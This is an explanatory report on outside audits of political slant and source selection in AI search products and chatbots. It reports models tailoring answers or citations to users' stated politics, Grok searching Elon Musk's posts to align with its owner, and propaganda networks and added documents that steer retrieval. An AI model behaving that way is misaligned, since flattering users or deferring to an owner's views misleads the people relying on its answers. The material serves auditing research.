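Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, used less loaded questions, such as "Should LGBT rights be protected by law?" On 7 and 8 December 2025, they sent 11,500 queries, including 1,000 debate questions, to Google Search and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected any AI Overviews Google displayed. On the debate questions, 33.4% of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. The products took sides on questions such as whether armies should use robots and whether governments should restrict meat consumption to limit global warming.

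An answer that opens with "yes" may still present the other side further down. The figures also combine yes and no answers, so they don't show which way either product leaned. But both products use Gemini models, so the large gap between them suggests that the way Google builds each product matters. The cause could be the instructions, the retrieved pages or the exact model version, and the audit does not show which.

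### Different products, different sources

The two Google products also drew on mostly different pages. For debate questions, the average Jaccard similarity between their source lists was 0.10. This measure divides the number of shared sources by the number of distinct sources across both lists. Each product listed nine or ten sources per query on average, so they typically shared about two. AI Overviews overlapped somewhat more with Google's ordinary results, with a similarity of 0.24, or three to four shared sources.

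Grossman and colleagues did not label the stance of the pages, but they found one reason for the differences. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that both Google Search and AI Overviews used, including *The New York Times*, the BBC and Reuters. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended, a setting that lets websites keep their content out of Gemini's training and answers. If publishers that opt out differ politically from those that don't, Gemini's document pool will lean to one side without anyone at Google intending it.

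*Answer Bubbles* compared a wider range of systems, using 1,000 queries on each of 11 topics. Only about a quarter of the 100 websites cited most by GPT-4o-mini with web search overlapped with Google's. Social media supplied 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's citations, compared with 8.5% of those in Google's AI Overviews.

The wording also differed, with tentative words such as "perhaps" 40% rarer in GPT-4o-mini's answers with web search than without it, and 60% rarer in AI Overviews. According to the paper's abstract, confident language was preserved, but in its published averages words expressing certainty also fell, by about 30% and 50%. The study shows that two people who ask the same question can get quite different accounts. It did not measure ideological leaning, so it does not show that any product favours one side.

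Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan audited Reddit Answers, which writes answers from discussions on Reddit, in *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (September 2026). They submitted each of 10,000 questions, drawn from 20 advice and support communities, three times. Unlike most auditors, they could compare the comments the product used with those it didn't use, in a collection of 14.68 million comments, because Reddit's discussions are public.

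Reddit Answers strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It was also more likely to use formal, directive comments than accounts of personal experience, and it removed much of the first-person language when rewriting the comments it used. The audit used questions that sought advice, so it doesn't show what happens in political disputes. If the product handles those discussions the same way, an unpopular opinion with few votes would tend to be left out of answers, even without an instruction to exclude it.

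### Whether products adapt to the user

An audit can detect a system that favors the user's views only if it varies something that reveals those views, such as the slant of the question, the user's stated politics or a stored memory. Few audits do this, and their results are mixed.

There is little evidence on slanted questions. Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5 deep research why we should ban bottled water and then why we should not. Each answer argued mainly for the side in the question. In the second, the product reported that bottled water has the smallest environmental footprint of any packaged drink and that one university's ban had increased plastic waste. The researchers call this sycophantic, but both questions explicitly asked for one side's reasons, and *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) reports that language models follow an explicit request to support or challenge a claim very consistently,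 while an implied leaning affects them much less.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) found no evidence that AI Overviews echoed the positive or negative tone of queries about pregnancy and baby care. Google may have prevented this, or these topics may have more widely agreed answers than political ones.

Stating the user's politics also seemed to make little difference to which types of publisher the models cited, such as parties, news media or social platforms, in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026). The study covers 3,861 answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search, to questions asked in May 2026 about the policies of 13 American and Japanese parties. Mochizuki and Noguchi told each model that the user was progressive, conservative, or neutral with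 no political knowledge.

However, a progressive newspaper and a conservative one both count as news media, so a model could have switched between them without affecting the result. The questions also asked what a party's position was rather than whether it was right, which left the model less room to please the user.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) measured the stance of answers in 7,500 scripted conversations with six models. The simulated user revealed a political view over several messages, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion in 93% of its answers. Its positions agreed with strongly liberal users, averaging 8.4 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), but were a compromise for strongly conservative users, averaging 4.8.

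Google's Gemma 4 never took a position on abortion. Claude Opus 4.8 took one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3% of its answers to everyone else. On climate change, five of the six models held the same position for every user. The experiment tested how models answer, not whether a search product retrieves different documents for different users.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) tested GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website. The researchers gave it typical Republican or Democratic views on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes, through either custom instructions or memory, then asked eight questions on other topics. The answers matched the politics that ChatGPT could infer. Answers for the Republican user mentioned the economy and local matters more often, while those for the Democratic user mentioned democracy and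 global matters more often.

This was a small qualitative study, so it cannot show how large the effect is. It also shows that memory is hard to audit from outside. ChatGPT stored nothing when the researchers repeated their statements ten times, and it saved the Democratic user's view on abortion only after eight messages of discussion.

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, avoided this difficulty by building an open test system and inserting the memories directly. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that spread a false claim or conspiracy theory. Only a short memory about the user changed. Hagar scored the first three articles that each answer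 cited:

balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / articles counted

A memory that the user was a Republican raised the score by 0.125, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one of every five answers. A memory that the user was a Democrat lowered the score by 0.035, which could be due to chance. A memory that the user liked a particular publisher had the largest effect, making that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three citations. A memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

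Without any memory, all six models leaned left, with scores from −0.10 to −0.36, so adapting to a Republican could make the sources more balanced. GPT-6.1 Sol's score moved from −0.36 to about −0.12, closer to the user's side but still left of centre.

Another memory described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. This memory raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited the false or conspiratorial article from 24% to 54%. OpenAI's models never cited those articles. A citation puts the article in front of the user, even if the answer doesn't endorse it.

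Hagar's results show that a model can select different sources for different users even when the search results are identical. They don't show how often commercial products do this, since the memories those products store about users are longer and messier, and may also change what the product searches for. None of these audits varied the user's known views in a commercial search product and measured the stance of its answers on a large scale, so whether any major product is a consonant system remains largely untested.

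### Grok's searches for Elon Musk's posts

A product can also slant its retrieval regardless of who the user is. Soon after Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's own posts before answering contested questions. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking Grok which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The steps Grok displayed included a search of the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject.

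Willison found no instruction to do this in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. The prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of controversial topics. He suspected that Grok had inferred that Musk owned xAI, the company that made it. xAI similarly said that when someone asked what Grok thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI said it had changed the prompt to address this.

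Grok could search all of X and the web, but it wrote a query that excluded nearly everyone, so the case does not fit neatly as either a one-sided pool of sources or a biased instruction. Outsiders discovered the query only because the product displayed its searches. They could confirm that Grok had done this, but could not tell how often or whether its training had encouraged it.

Later evidence concerns Grok's opinions more than its searches. In Timoneda's 2026 test, Grok 4.3 declined to take a position in 85% of its answers on abortion. When it did take one, its answers averaged 4.1 for strongly liberal users and 0.1 for strongly conservative ones, so it agreed with conservatives but not with liberals. These results don't show whether Grok still consults Musk's posts.

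### The Pravda network and gaps in the sources

Outsiders may try to slant a product by publishing pages for it to find. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. NewsGuard presented this as evidence that the network was successfully feeding propaganda to AI systems.

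Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed that interpretation in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. When they tested four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. Those references appeared mostly in answers to narrow questions that reliable sources had hardly covered. The researchers concluded that these gaps, known as data voids, explained the results better than successful manipulation did.

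The two figures differ partly because the prompts differed. NewsGuard tested only false claims the network had spread, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for help promoting it. Its figure measures how chatbots respond to difficult prompts and probably overstates what ordinary users encounter.

Both explanations can be true at once. A campaign can publish pages to influence AI systems, and those pages can reach the answers mainly because nobody else has written about the subject. Controlled attacks on retrieval have shown that a few added documents can shift answers, but a list of citations cannot show whether the publisher intended this.

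Grossman and colleagues recorded a Google AI Overview that named Jake Paul the winner of his boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before the fight took place. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, had declared him the winner. There was no apparent campaign behind the error. AI Overviews appeared for only 8.1% of trending queries, perhaps because Google holds them back when reliable information is scarce.

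Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, sent 712 queries about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detection tool classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. This suggests that large-scale automated publishing can get pages cited, but the figure does not show who published the pages or which side they took, and some of them may be accurate.

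### What an outside audit can establish

An audit can show what a product answered on a particular date. If the audit repeats the queries, it can also show that the product treats two kinds of question or user differently. Repetition is needed because both the sources and the answers vary by chance. When Grossman and colleagues ran 100 queries twice, the average Jaccard similarity between the two sets of sources was 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. A difference between the results for a Republican and a Democratic user means little unless it is larger than the difference between the results for two identical users.

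Results can also go out of date quickly. Timoneda found that Grok 4.3 no longer moved toward liberal users' views on abortion, as Grok 3 had, although its average position had hardly changed. An audit that reported only the average would have missed the change.

Audits do not show how answers affect people, because nobody in them uses the product to form an opinion. Venkit and colleagues warn that one-sided answers may create echo chambers, but they cannot test this with their data. Experiments with users provide better evidence of these effects and of how often people notice the bias.

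Causes are also hard to identify from outside. Mochizuki and Noguchi tried to separate retrieval from the choice of citations by comparing each product's sources with results from Brave, an independent search engine. For questions about US opposition parties, the share of citations to the party's own websites differed from Brave's share by an average of 39 percentage points for GPT-5 and 16 for Claude. GPT-5 might choose official pages more often from its search results, or its searches might return more of them. The comparison can't show which explanation is right because the products don't disclose which search engines they use.

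To separate a biased pool from a biased instruction, an auditor would first need a full record of how the product wrote each answer. That record would include the search queries, every passage that came back, the operator's instructions and any memory of the user. Hagar's test system logs this kind of information. The auditor could then rerun the questions with one part changed at a time. In this invented example, the figures are stance scores:

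| | Operator's instructions | Neutral instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents the product retrieved** | +0.50 | +0.40 |
| **Balanced documents** | +0.15 | +0.05 |

Balancing the documents lowers the score by 0.35, while neutral instructions lower it by only 0.10. The documents therefore cause most of the bias, and the remaining 0.05 may come from the model itself. The auditor should also let the model search again under the neutral instructions, since instructions can affect the queries it writes.

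This test would show that the retrieved documents were one-sided, but not why. To find out why, the auditor would need to search the pool directly. If the pool contains good opposing documents that the product never retrieves, the cause is the retriever or the queries. If it contains none, the pool itself is one-sided.

Deliberate and accidental bias can look the same in a product's answers, so auditors need other evidence to show intent, such as internal messages and records of who changed the instructions or the pool of sources.
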